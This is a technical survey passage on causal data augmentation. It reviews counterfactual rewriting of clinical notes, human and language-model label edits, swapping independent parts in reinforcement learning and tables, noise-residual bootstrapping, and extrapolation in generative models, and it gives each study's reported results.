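The bias experiment tests the frozen condition, since it changed only the view. Xing and colleagues tested arrows between attributes separately, using a hand-drawn graph in which age affects effusion and effusion affects the view. Edits that added or removed an effusion succeeded 83% of the time whether the view changed too or stayed fixed, but the images were less realistic and harder to change back when the view changed. They did not train a classifier on the images made with this graph.

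## Rewriting text to break the link between style and label

Clinical notes reflect their writers' style, and a hospital may send most patients with a certain condition to the same few doctors. A classifier trained on the notes can then learn to recognise the writer instead of the illness, and do badly at a hospital with other staff. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) try to break the link between style and diagnosis by estimating how each note would have read if another caregiver had written it.

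### The same patient, another caregiver

Their causal graph is

$$C \leftrightarrow Y \rightarrow X^* \rightarrow X \leftarrow C$$

Y is the patient's condition, C is the caregiver and X is the note. X* is the information about the condition that the note would contain no matter who wrote it. The double-headed arrow represents the correlation between caregiver and condition, which can differ at another hospital. The other mechanisms stay the same, so a classifier that uses only X* should work at both hospitals.

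Nobody observes X* directly, so Feder and colleagues train on several versions of each note, one in each caregiver's style, all with the original label. If the versions are accurate, each condition appears equally often in every style.

A caregiver's style is hard to separate from the patients that caregiver treats. Suppose a doctor mostly treats people with high blood pressure and always records it. A language model that imitates this doctor may invent a blood-pressure reading for another doctor's patient. To avoid this, Feder and colleagues match similar patients using auxiliary data (medications, lab results and vital signs). They assume that among patients with the same auxiliary data, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what each caregiver would have written. The finished classifier doesn't need the auxiliary data.

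Their method, CATO, has two versions. The first works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes from a note, and produces no text. For example, caregiver A writes progress notes for two similar patients, and caregiver B writes the second patient's discharge summary. If one number in the second patient's embedding rises from 0.2 in A's note to 0.5 in B's summary, CATO adds the same 0.3 to the corresponding number for the first patient's progress note. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.4, the estimate for the summary that B would have written. This assumes that the change depends only on the caregiver and the auxiliary data.

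In the second version, a language model receives the original text and some texts about similar cases written in the target style, then rewrites the original.

In both versions, matched patients must also have the same label. If caregiver B never wrote about a patient with the condition, there is nobody to match, so CATO needs overlap just as reweighting does.

### When rewriting should beat reweighting

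Feder and colleagues compare two upper limits on how far a classifier's true error on balanced data can exceed its error in training. With N notes and probability 1 − δ, the excess is at most

$$\text{Reweighting:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{2d\log(1/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{d_\infty\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

$$\text{Rewriting:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}+\frac1K\sum_{c}D_c+\lambda$$

In the standard form of the first limit, d is the average squared weight and d_∞ is the largest weight. In the second, K is the number of caregivers, and D_c measures how much the rewritten notes for caregiver c differ, as a group, from notes that c would have written. The last term, λ, grows when rewritten notes no longer fit their labels.

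In the table of 1,000 X-rays, the average squared weight is 2.78 and the largest weight is 5, so with δ = 0.05 the limit for reweighting is 0.144. The limit for rewriting is 0.055 plus the two error terms, so rewriting has the better guarantee if those terms add up to less than about 0.09. With 100,000 patients in the same proportions, they would have to add up to less than 0.008. More data reduces the error that reweighting can add, but not the error from a rewriter that keeps making the same mistakes. These are only upper limits, so they don't show which method will do better on a particular data set.

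Feder and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation with eight artificial caregivers. They made the rewriting imperfect by moving each example only part of the way to its new style. With 600 examples and a strong correlation, rewriting beat reweighting even when it moved them only about 20% of the way. With more examples, reweighting did better. But this kind of error only leaves some of the old style in place, while a language model can also damage the medical content.

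### Results on notes and restaurant reviews

For the medical experiments, Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on MIMIC-III, a collection of over two million notes from a Boston hospital, and tested them on notes from other sources. The main results use the embedding version of CATO, which raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 in finding medical conditions in the notes, compared with PubMedBERT, a language model pretrained on biomedical abstracts. Reweighting and three other robust training methods also helped, but less. CATO did not help on new notes from MIMIC-III itself.

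A third task was to detect personal details left in anonymised notes. The F1 score on outside data was 66.9 with ordinary training, 66.5 with unguided rewriting, 70.0 with reweighting and 71.9 with CATO. Reweighting, which does not require estimating counterfactuals, achieved about three fifths of CATO's gain over ordinary training.

Feder and colleagues tested the rewriting version on restaurant reviews, using GPT-4 to rewrite them. The label was whether the overall rating was good, and they selected the reviews so that mentioning the food had a correlation of 0.72 with the label. The classifier was a logistic regression on word counts.

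| Training data | Accuracy, original reviews | Accuracy when the correlation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighted reviews | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Plus 1,000 rewrites in the style of a random review | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Plus 926 rewrites in the style of a review with the same ratings | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Plus 2,537 CATO rewrites | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Unlike the method in the row above it, CATO uses the causal graph to choose partners that differ in whether they mention food. But CATO also had almost three times as many rewrites, so the last 5 points may not all come from the graph. The random rewrites may have done badly because many had the wrong label. The published prompt instructs GPT-4 to give the review the same ratings as its partner, which would have caused this problem if Feder and colleagues used that prompt for random pairs.

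### Medical facts lost in rewriting

Feder and colleagues show an invented discharge note and a rewrite of it in another doctor's style. The original describes a 58-year-old man with shortness of breath, a history of hypertension and a chest X-ray showing changes in both lungs. The rewrite calls him "middle-aged", leaves out the hypertension and the X-ray, and mentions shortness of breath only as a reason to use an inhaler. A hypertension classifier would then train on a note labelled "hypertension" that no longer mentions it.

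Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, measured such losses on MIMIC-III notes. They tested a simplified version of CATO that asks a language model to change only the writing style and uses no matched patients. The rewrites kept 47% of the original medical terms and added new ones numbering 62% of the original total. When synonyms counted as the same concept, the figures were 72% and 38%. The rewriting models had at most a few billion parameters, so larger ones would probably do better.

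Their own method first uses a small medical model to mark the terms that the rewriter must keep. If the model marks a share r of these terms, and the rewriter alters a share ε of the marked ones and a share p of the unmarked ones, the expected share of terms lost is at most rε + (1 − r)p. With r = 0.8, ε = 0.05 and p = 0.5, that is 14%, compared with 50% if no terms are marked. In the experiment, the method kept 79% of the terms.

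The table shows how well two models predicted whether patients would return within 30 days and how long they would stay.

| Training notes | Readmission, BERT | Readmission, Qwen-3 | Error in length of stay, BERT | Error in length of stay, Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.1% | 52.6% | 15.4 days | 17.8 days |
| Simplified CATO | 73.0% | 55.2% | 13.5 days | 18.7 days |
| Marked terms kept | 75.7% | 59.9% | 13.1 days | 15.6 days |

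Protecting the medical terms gave the best averages, although the differences for Qwen-3 were hardly larger than the variation between runs. Choosing BERT over Qwen-3 improved readmission predictions far more than any rewriting did. All these tests used notes from the same collection, so they don't measure how well the models would do at another hospital.

### Changing the label and keeping the style

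Another approach changes the words that determine the label and leaves the rest of the text alone. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, and negative into positive, with as few changes as possible. A classifier trained on the original reviews had associated "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. Editors seldom change such words, so the words occur about equally often with both labels when the original and edited reviews are combined.

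This experiment did control for the amount of data. The table compares 3,400 original reviews with 1,700 originals plus an edited version of each. SVM is a simple classifier based on word counts, and BERT is a pretrained language model from 2018.

| Test data | SVM, originals | SVM, half edited | BERT, originals | BERT, half edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1% | 83.7% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
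| Edited film reviews | 54.3% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 74.7% | 77.1% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 61.2% | 66.5% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

BERT relied on the spurious words much less than the SVM did, but edited reviews still improved its accuracy on the three outside collections by 4 to 5 points. However, edited reviews cost more than the same number of ordinary ones. Each edit took about five minutes and cost 65 cents, while ordinary reviews usually come with a rating.

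The result did not carry over to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on 8,300 sentence pairs, most of them edited. On pairs from other sources, the model did no better than when trained on 8,300 unedited pairs. The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the unedited set.

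### Useful features that nobody edited

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why such edits can do harm. Suppose the first sentence describes two children eating pizza, and the second reads "The two children are eating something". An editor can make the second sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors always change the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, so it looks irrelevant to the label.

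A linear model with two useful features shows the effect. Let the label y be 1 or −1 with equal chance, and let

$$a = y + \text{noise},\qquad b = y + \text{noise}$$

where the noise terms are independent and follow N(0,1). Least squares on the original data predicts y from (a + b)/3, and the sign of this prediction is right 92% of the time. Now give every example an edited copy in which the label flips, a moves to the other side (from an average of y to an average of −y), and b stays the same. In the combined data, a still follows the label. But b agrees with it in the originals and disagrees in the copies, so their correlation is zero. The best prediction becomes a/2, which is right only 84% of the time on the original data. Where a is uninformative and only b reflects the label, accuracy falls from 76% to 50%.

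A spurious feature that nobody edits loses its weight in the same way, which is the purpose of the edits. The edits can't distinguish it from b, so they help only if the gain from dropping spurious features exceeds the loss from dropping useful ones. Joshi and He work this out for a case in which the useful features together are as informative as the spurious ones. If m is the edited features' share of the useful signal, they find that editing does worse than no editing when m is below about 0.77. Their algebra leaves out the correlation between edited and unedited features that comes from the shared label. With it included, the error is

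$$\frac12-\frac{m}{1+m}$$

compared with 1/6 without edits, so the threshold is m = 1/2. In this case, edits do harm when they cover less than half of the useful signal.

Joshi and He sorted human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Compared with training on the same number of ordinary pairs, training on pairs edited by inserting words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%. But it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 67.8% on pairs where editors had replaced words, and from 69.3% to 55.0% where they had added or removed a negation. The harm mostly disappeared when edited pairs made up only a tenth of a larger training set, because the model could still learn from the ordinary pairs that the other features were useful.

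With all types of edit together, the benefit depended on the pretrained model. On MultiNLI, which draws its sentences from other sources, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with equally many ordinary pairs, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary pairs. Edits can also strengthen a spurious correlation. Editors often create a contradiction by adding "not", so negation words were even more strongly correlated with contradiction in the edited data. On sentences where negation words suggest the wrong label, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

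### Edits by newer language models

Language models can now make such edits cheaply, but not reliably in every field. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked six models for small changes to clinical cases that would change the correct answer, and found that only 228 of 900 attempts were valid. Most often, the model made a medically reasonable change that left the answer the same. If such a case were used as training data, it would have the wrong label.

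Checking the edits helps. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) used GPT-5-mini to rewrite the first sentence of each pair while keeping the second, so that a phrase such as "nobody is" no longer predicted contradiction. Two language models had to approve every edit. A small classifier, already trained on about 550,000 ordinary pairs, then trained on the edits. The share of cases in which it classified both the original and its edited version correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 89.4% to 84.1%, or to 88.4% when ordinary pairs made up half of the new training data. A few thousand more ordinary pairs would hardly have produced the same gain, but the test edits came from the same pipeline as the training edits, so the classifier may partly have learned patterns specific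 to GPT-5-mini's writing.

*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) also found that filtering matters. Its checked edits raised accuracy on altered reviews from 62.8% to 74.6%, while edits from a prompt alone raised it to 68.7%. Ordinary accuracy rose only from 87.2% to 88.4%.

Gains on ordinary test data are small or absent when the baseline is already strong. In *Macro* (2026), fine-tuning on the original data left little room for improvement on two multilingual data sets, and adding directly generated edits lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%. Only edits from a model specially trained to write them helped on both. Human-written edits are a more independent test of robustness, and results on them depend on the task. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), edits by language models generally helped on a topic-classification set but made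 classifiers less robust on English inference, where human edits had also failed.

Few of the newer experiments control for the amount of training data the way Kaushik and colleagues did. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compares training on 500 examples plus their edited versions with training on the same 500 alone, and *iFlip* (2026) also uses only the original data as its baseline. A gain in either comparison could come from having more text. Most of this work also trains fairly small classifiers, and *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that fine-tuning large language models on edited examples has received little attention.

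## Swapping causally independent parts in tables and control tasks

If a causal graph shows that two parts of a data point don't influence each other, we can make a new data point by taking one part from one real data point and the other part from another. Pasting a real bird onto another real background works the same way. Only the combination is new. Each value is copied from a real measurement and stays correct, whereas rewriting a clinical note can lose a diagnosis.

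### Two balls on a track

Suppose two balls, A and B, roll along a straight track, and a camera records their positions in centimetres now and one second later. This before-and-after pair is called a transition.

| Transition | Ball A | Ball B |
|---|---|---|
| First recording | 1 → 2 | 5 → 4 |
| Second recording | 4 → 5 | 9 → 8 |
| A from the first, B from the second | 1 → 2 | 9 → 8 |
| A from the second, B from the first | 4 → 5 | 5 → 4 |

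The third row is correct, because the balls are too far apart to affect each other. The last row is false, because the balls would have to pass through each other. If the balls have equal weight and bounce without losing energy, they collide at 4.5, and then A returns to 4 and B to 5.

With n recordings in which the balls don't touch, there are n choices for A and n for B, so we can form up to n² transitions. A hundred recordings give 10,000, minus any in which the balls would collide. The extra transitions are useful to a program that must handle both balls at once, because they include many more arrangements of the two, but they contain no new information about how a single ball rolls.

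A collision in the original recording causes a different error. If A bounced off B and we paste A's movement into a recording where B is far away, A appears to turn round for no reason.

### A separate graph for each moment

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) applies this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each state. Its method, CoDA, uses a local causal graph, which contains only the arrows active in the current state. An ordinary causal graph is little help here because any ball may hit any other at some point, so the graph needs arrows between all of them. CoDA stores the local graph as a mask, a table of ones and zeros that shows which parts of the current state and action affect which parts of the next state.

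CoDA generates a transition in four steps:

1. It computes the masks of two recorded transitions.
2. It picks a group of objects and actions that has no connection to the rest in either mask.
3. It copies that group's current state, action and next state from the second transition into the first.
4. It computes the mask of the result, and discards the result if the group is no longer separate.

If the mask is correct, the last step removes the false row from the table. Both recordings must also have the same mechanisms, so the motion of a puck sliding across ice can't be pasted into a recording made on a dry floor.

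In some experiments, Pitis and colleagues inferred the masks from the attention weights of a transformer network trained to predict the next state. These weights control how much each input contributes to each output. The table shows success rates in the video game Pong for a program that learned only from stored recordings. MBPO is a competing method that generates transitions with seven learned models of the game.

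| Recorded transitions | Recordings only | With MBPO | With CoDA (3 generated per real one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2% | 18.5% | 40.9% |
| 50,000 | 22.8% | 36.6% | 64.4% |
| 100,000 | 63.0% | 66.4% | 82.7% |
| 250,000 | 78.2% | 77.9% | 87.8% |

In a game with four bouncing objects, learning sped up when a transformer supplied the masks for CoDA, and sped up more with the true masks from the simulator. Learning went poorly when the same transformer predicted the next states itself. A network can therefore be accurate enough to show what affects what, but too inaccurate for its predictions to replace the recordings.

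For robots that push or slide objects, the experiments used a hand-written rule that objects more than 10 cm apart don't affect each other. Adding CoDA roughly halved the amount of experience the learning method needed. None of these experiments tested swapping objects without any mask.

### Inferring only what the robot influences

Inferring a complete mask is hard in a scene with many objects. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, simplify the task for robots. Their method, CAIAC, assumes that objects affect one another so rarely that it can ignore those arrows. It infers only whether the robot's action A affects each object j in the current state s, using the mutual information

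$$C^j(s)=I(S'_j;\,A\mid S=s)$$

where S′ⱼ is the object's next state. Suppose the robot either pushes or waits, with equal chance. If a cup moves exactly when the robot pushes, the measure is 1 bit. If the cup is out of reach, its next state is the same either way, and the measure is 0. CAIAC estimates these values with a learned model. When an object's value is below a fixed threshold, CAIAC can replace that object's movement with one from another recording in which the robot wasn't influencing it either.

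CAIAC skips CoDA's final check because the check would apply the learned model to states unlike those in its training data. CAIAC therefore keeps a few impossible transitions, such as one in which an open door occupies the same space as the robot's arm.

The main test used recordings of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. The recordings follow a few fixed sequences, so, for example, the light is on only when the microwave is open. In the test, other objects often started in unfamiliar states. The table gives success rates.

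| Task | Recordings only | CoDA | CoDA, action influence only | CAIAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 7% | 18% | 16% | 81% |
| Microwave | 1% | 7% | 0% | 75% |
| Burner | 1% | 1% | 0% | 13% |
| Sliding cabinet | 7% | 10% | 2% | 14% |
| Light switch | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Hinged cabinet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The method in the fourth column makes the same simplification as CAIAC but infers influence from a transformer's attention weights. In a simpler version of the kitchen, these weights indicated that the action had little influence on anything, even the robot's own arm. The method therefore swaps parts almost freely, which makes it a rough substitute for an ablation that removes the graph. On every task except the kettle, it did no better than the recordings alone, whereas swapping helped much more when the inferred arrows were right.

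Armengol Urpí and colleagues suspect that the other tasks remained hard because the recordings don't show how to perform them from the arm's starting position; swapping objects can't add the missing arm movements.

More data also makes swapping less useful. In a task with two cubes to push, CAIAC improved results when the dataset had 4,000 recorded attempts but not when it had 20,000, which already covered enough arrangements. CoDA with inferred masks made results worse at both dataset sizes. CoDA's earlier success at pushing had relied on the 10 cm rule.

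### Choosing which unseen states to generate

CoDA can only swap groups that are completely separate. If one hook can move two boxes, the hook and both boxes form a single group, and CoDA can't combine the boxes in new ways. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction by predicting the next state instead of copying it. Its learned model predicts each object's next state from that object's parents in the local graph, so it can handle a new arrangement as long as each set of parents resembles those in the training data.

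When MoCoDA chooses new states, it keeps the distribution of each parent set as it was in the recordings and otherwise combines the sets as freely as possible (formally, it picks the distribution with the highest entropy). In the hook example, each box's position relative to the hook must be familiar from the recordings, but the two boxes can be in a combination of positions that was never recorded.

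Combining parts freely makes some useful states extremely rare, because they occur only when several objects are in unusual positions at once. One variant, MoCoDA-U, therefore spreads the states more evenly. Another, MoCoDA-P, favours states that matter for the task, which requires knowing the task in advance.

In the hardest test, a robot had to sweep two boxes to the same side of a table. The recordings showed it sweeping only one box at a time. A program trained only on these recordings succeeded in 0.7% of attempts. For this test, MoCoDA-P covered the possible pairs of box positions about evenly.

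| Generated states | Model that follows the local graph | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| MoCoDA | 38.7% | 29.3% |
| MoCoDA-P | 84.0% | 26.0% |

The program was given the local graph and didn't have to infer it. With MoCoDA-P, ignoring the graph in the model lowered success by 58 points, though the figures are averages of only three runs. Even the model that ignored the graph worked on states chosen using the parent sets, so the ablation doesn't remove all the causal knowledge. The choice of states mattered about as much as the graph, with the better choice raising success from 38.7% to 84.0%.

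The graph accounted for less of the improvement in an easier test. The program had to cross a square from one corner to the opposite one, using recordings that covered a route around the edge but not the diagonal. With the best learning algorithm, it took an average of 40.0 steps after training on the recordings alone, 21.4 with CoDA and 20.7 with MoCoDA-U. Starting the learned model from completely random states reduced the average to 26.1, which is about 70% of the improvement from MoCoDA-U.

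### Building one row from several

The columns of a table usually affect one another, so their values can be swapped between rows only when other columns are held fixed. Suppose an illness causes both fever and cough, and the two symptoms are otherwise unrelated. Ten ill patients then give 100 valid combinations of fever and cough, but it would be a mistake to combine an ill patient's fever with a healthy patient's cough.

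Teshima and Sugiyama (2021), in *Incorporating Causal Graphical Prior Knowledge into Predictive Modeling via Simple Data Augmentation*, extend this to any causal graph. They build a new row one column at a time, causes before effects, and copy each value from some real row. If column j comes from row $i_j$, the new row gets the weight

$$w=\prod_j \frac{K\big(pa_j-pa_j^{(i_j)}\big)}{\sum_k K\big(pa_j-pa_j^{(k)}\big)}$$

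Here $pa_j$ holds the parent values already chosen for the new row, $pa_j^{(k)}$ holds the same columns in real row k, and K is large when the two are close. Suppose age affects blood pressure, the new row has age 30, and the real patients are aged 30, 32 and 60. If K is bell-shaped with a width of 2 years, the new row takes its blood pressure from the first patient with weight 0.62, from the second with weight 0.38, and from the third with weight close to zero.

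With n rows and D columns, there are $n^D$ possible new rows, or about 10²¹ for 85 rows and 11 columns. The program therefore discards a row as soon as its weight falls below a threshold. The final predictor trains on both the real and the recombined rows, with half of the total weight on each set, to guard against errors in the graph.

Teshima and Sugiyama prove an upper limit on how much worse the resulting predictor can be than the best one available. Recombination reduces overfitting, but treating similar parent values as equal adds some error. The proof assumes that the graph is correct and that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't cover use in a different setting.

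Their experiments on six data sets stay within one distribution too. Experts supplied the graphs for two of the sets, which cover 11 proteins and lipids in cells (853 rows) and people's social status (1,380 rows). On these two, recombination reduced squared error by 3–7% on average when 10–40% of the rows were available for training. For the other four, a program inferred the graphs from all the rows, including the test rows. Even with that advantage, recombination helped little, except on two sets of wine ratings, where it reduced error by up to 4% when training rows were scarce.

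The contrast suggests that an accurate graph matters, as Teshima and Sugiyama conclude, but the data sets also differ in other ways. The only baseline was training on the original rows. Testing the method with a deliberately wrong graph, or with none, would have shown how much the graph contributed.

Poinsot and Leite (2023), in *A Guide for Practical Use of ADMG Causal Data Augmentation*, tested the method on simulated tables with the correct graph. It improved XGBoost, a widely used predictor made of decision trees, only when the table had at least 300 rows. It also spread the effect of outliers to the new rows, and helped only within a narrow range of thresholds. They recommend the method for refining the estimated distribution, not for making up for a lack of data. Unlike Teshima and Sugiyama, they trained on the recombined rows without adding the real ones, which may explain why their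 results on small tables were worse.

### Swapping the noise instead of the values

In the two-equation model, Y is 3X plus noise. The noise is independent of X, so it can be swapped between rows, but the values of X or Y can't be, because Y depends on X. For example, the rows (2, 6.5) and (−1, −2) have noise terms of 0.5 and 1. Swapping the noise gives (2, 7) and (−1, −2.5), two new rows that fit the equation.

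Gajewski, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026), in *Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping*, do this for every column that has parents. The graph can come from an expert or an inference program, and they fit each column's equation to the data. They report better predictions. For linear models with Gaussian noise, they prove that a correct graph reduces the expected squared error by an amount proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of rows, so a reduction of 0.05 with 100 rows would become 0.005 with 1,000.

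Mohebbi, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Residual Data Augmentation for Regression*, keep each row's noise and change its inputs. Their method, CRDA, needs no graph from the user:

1. Train an ordinary predictor ĝ and compute each row's residual, ẑ = y − ĝ(x), which serves as an estimate of its noise.
2. Exclude any input that the PC algorithm links directly to the residual, or that correlates strongly with it.
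3. Multiply some of the remaining inputs by a random factor to get x′. The range was most often between 0.3 and 1.7.
4. Label the new row y′ = ĝ(x′) + ẑ.
5. Use cross-validation to compare predictors trained with and without the new rows, and keep the original predictor unless the improvement is statistically significant.

Suppose the predictor estimates a house's price at $300,000, but a bidding war pushed the actual price to $320,000. If a better garage raises the estimate to $310,000, CRDA adds a house with that garage and a price of $330,000. The $20,000 difference is the noise, inferred by abduction as in the first section, but here the accuracy of the equation depends on the predictor.

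On nine public data sets, CRDA reduced squared error by an average of 22.9% for a small neural network and 6.4% for XGBoost. These averages include cases that the final test would have rejected. The neural network's largest reduction on a full data set was 47%, on records of Parkinson's patients, but XGBoost had a lower error there even without new rows. Linear regression gained nothing, which makes sense because the new rows scatter around the line it has already fitted.

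On most data sets, CRDA also did better than five other ways of generating data, and it avoided their worst failures. However, Mohebbi and colleagues tuned CRDA's settings for each data set and left the other methods at their recommended defaults.

They ran an ablation that skips the second step and changes every input. The table shows the change in the neural network's squared error.

| Data set | Every input changed | Inputs changed, label kept | CRDA |
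|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | −16.1% | −12.4% | −38.9% |
| Energy efficiency | −14.5% | −2.7% | −38.8% |
| Parkinson's | −13.5% | +0.6% | −58.4% |

CRDA does much better than the version without the screen, but it also changes fewer inputs at a time, typically two and at most five. Changing the same number of randomly chosen inputs would have been a fairer test of the inferred graph. All of these experiments split the data at random, so the gains apply to small samples, not to shifted data.

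CRDA assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the changed inputs once the other inputs are fixed. Mohebbi and colleagues warn that a hidden cause of both an input and the target can violate this assumption, and that the PC algorithm may miss it. In some cases, no test on the residuals could detect the hidden cause. For example, let U and V be independent and follow N(0,1), and let X = U + V and Y = U, with only X and Y recorded. The best predictor of Y is X/2, which leaves the residual (U − V)/2. This residual is independent of X, so X passes the screen. Whenever CRDA raises X by 2, it raises Y by 1, although changing X in reality would not change Y. The new rows are therefore suitable for predicting Y in the same population, but not for predicting what happens when someone changes X.

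## When a generated point outside the data can be correct

A swapped recording copies each of its values from a real measurement. A generator that draws an unrecorded combination or value has to calculate part of it, and the training data alone can't settle whether the result is right. Compare two rules:

$$g_1(x)=x,\qquad g_2(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x\le 1\\ x+(x-1)^2 & \text{if } x>1\end{cases}$$

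The functions g₁ and g₂ are equal from 0 to 1, so no amount of data from that range can distinguish them. g₂ also has no kink at 1, but at x = 3 it gives 7, while g₁ gives 3.

*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition for avoiding this problem: any two generators in the permitted class that match on the training data must also match on the new points. Straight lines meet this condition because two points determine a line, but smooth curves in general don't. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the form of the mechanism, which a causal graph doesn't supply. Labels for the true factors don't remove the problem either, although they helped separate size from colour.

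### Changing one layer of a generator

*A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (Besserve, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studies generators whose layers correspond to real mechanisms. In its toy example, the first layer marks two positions and the second draws an eye at each. Stretching the first layer's output moves the eyes apart without making either eye wider, so the generator can draw a spacing that never occurred in training.

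This works only if training finds the right layers, but the data constrain only the layers' combined output. In a simplified version of the model, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by its own factors. The table shows three pairs of layers that fit the same data. The intervention reverses the order of the first layer's factors.

| | First layer | Second layer | Output | Output after the intervention |
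|---|---|---|---|---|
| True layers | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 2, 1, 4, 2 |
| Equal layers | 1, 1.41, 1.41, 2 | 1, 1.41, 1.41, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Layers exchanged | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 2 |

Besserve and colleagues count layers as independent if large factors in one don't tend to coincide with large factors in the other. With a and b for the two lists and angle brackets for an average, they measure this by

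$$\rho=\frac{\langle a^2b^2\rangle}{\langle a^2\rangle\langle b^2\rangle}$$

The ratio is 1 for the true layers and 1.23 for the equal ones. It is also 1 for the exchanged layers, so a ratio of 1 doesn't prove that an intervention will give the right result.

They show that stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training networks on random samples, drifts towards equal layers in this model. They also prove, for a one-dimensional version of the eye generator, that stretching gives the right set of pictures only if the learned layers match the true ones up to a constant factor. Both results assume that the true process has the same layered form as the generator, and the second also assumes a perfect fit to the data.

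In a VAE trained on celebrity photographs, stretching an intermediate layer by half moved the eyes apart and mostly preserved the size of each eye. Stretching a finer layer caused distortions, which grew between 10,000 and 50,000 training steps, but grew less when training also pushed the ratio towards 1. This fits the predicted drift, but Besserve and colleagues measured distortion against a copy of the whole face stretched sideways, which isn't how a face with wider-set eyes would look. They also changed the last layer to produce fluorescent hair, which is very rare in such photographs. They suggest training classifiers on pictures like these but did not test this.

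### The missing cell of a grid

A stronger assumption can determine a new combination exactly. Suppose a picture has two factors, a and b, each with two values, and the table shows the brightness of one pixel.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 10 | 15 |
| a₂ | 30 | missing |

If the brightness is a sum, x = f(a) + g(b), then

$$f(a_2)+g(b_2)=\underbrace{f(a_2)+g(b_1)}_{30}+\underbrace{f(a_1)+g(b_2)}_{15}-\underbrace{\big(f(a_1)+g(b_1)\big)}_{10}=35$$

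The missing cell equals the sum of its two neighbours minus the opposite corner. We don't need to know f or g separately.

If there is also an interaction that is zero in the three known cells and c in the fourth, the answer becomes 35 + c, and the known cells contain no information about c. If the factors multiply instead of adding, the answer is 30 × 15/10 = 45. A table of such products is the simplest case of the low-rank assumption, which *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) mentions as one way to predict unseen combinations.

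Objects that cover their background also break the sum rule. Suppose a pixel has a value of 50 when the background is forest and 80 when it is water, and a white bird in front of the forest raises it to 200. The sum rule predicts 230 for the bird in front of water, but the bird hides the water, so the correct value is still 200. Sauer and Geiger's fixed rule for combining an object with a background handles this case because it uses a mask to replace the background with the object.

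When two opposite cells are missing, even a correct sum rule can't determine their values. If we know only that the a₁b₁ cell is 10 and the a₂b₂ cell is 35, the other two must add up to 45, but they could be 15 and 30 or 5 and 40. The X-rays in which every ill patient was a woman are also missing two opposite cells.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that if a network represents two concepts as the sum of a vector for each, and these vectors are linearly independent, a linear classifier needs training examples of each value in only two combinations. With ten animals and ten backgrounds, that is 20 of the 100 pairs. The vectors can stop being linearly independent as the number of values grows.

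### Additive decoders

The grid has labelled factors. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, prove a similar result for unlabelled pictures. Their decoder is a sum of separate networks:

$$f(z)=\sum_B f^{(B)}(z_B)$$

Each block of codes z_B describes one object, for example by its height and horizontal position. If the autoencoder reconstructs the training pictures perfectly and the assumptions below hold, each block matches one real object. The decoder is then correct for any combination of block values that each appeared in training, even if those values never appeared together.

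| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The true picture is a sum of one image per object | One object hides another, and the sum gives the wrong pixels |
| The images change with the factors in a sufficiently nonlinear way | Blends of the factors reconstruct the pictures equally well |
| The training combinations form one connected region | A block describes one object in one region and another object elsewhere |
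| Different factor values always give different pictures | Two identical objects can trade places without changing the picture |
| The new combination is possible in reality | The decoder draws an impossible scene |

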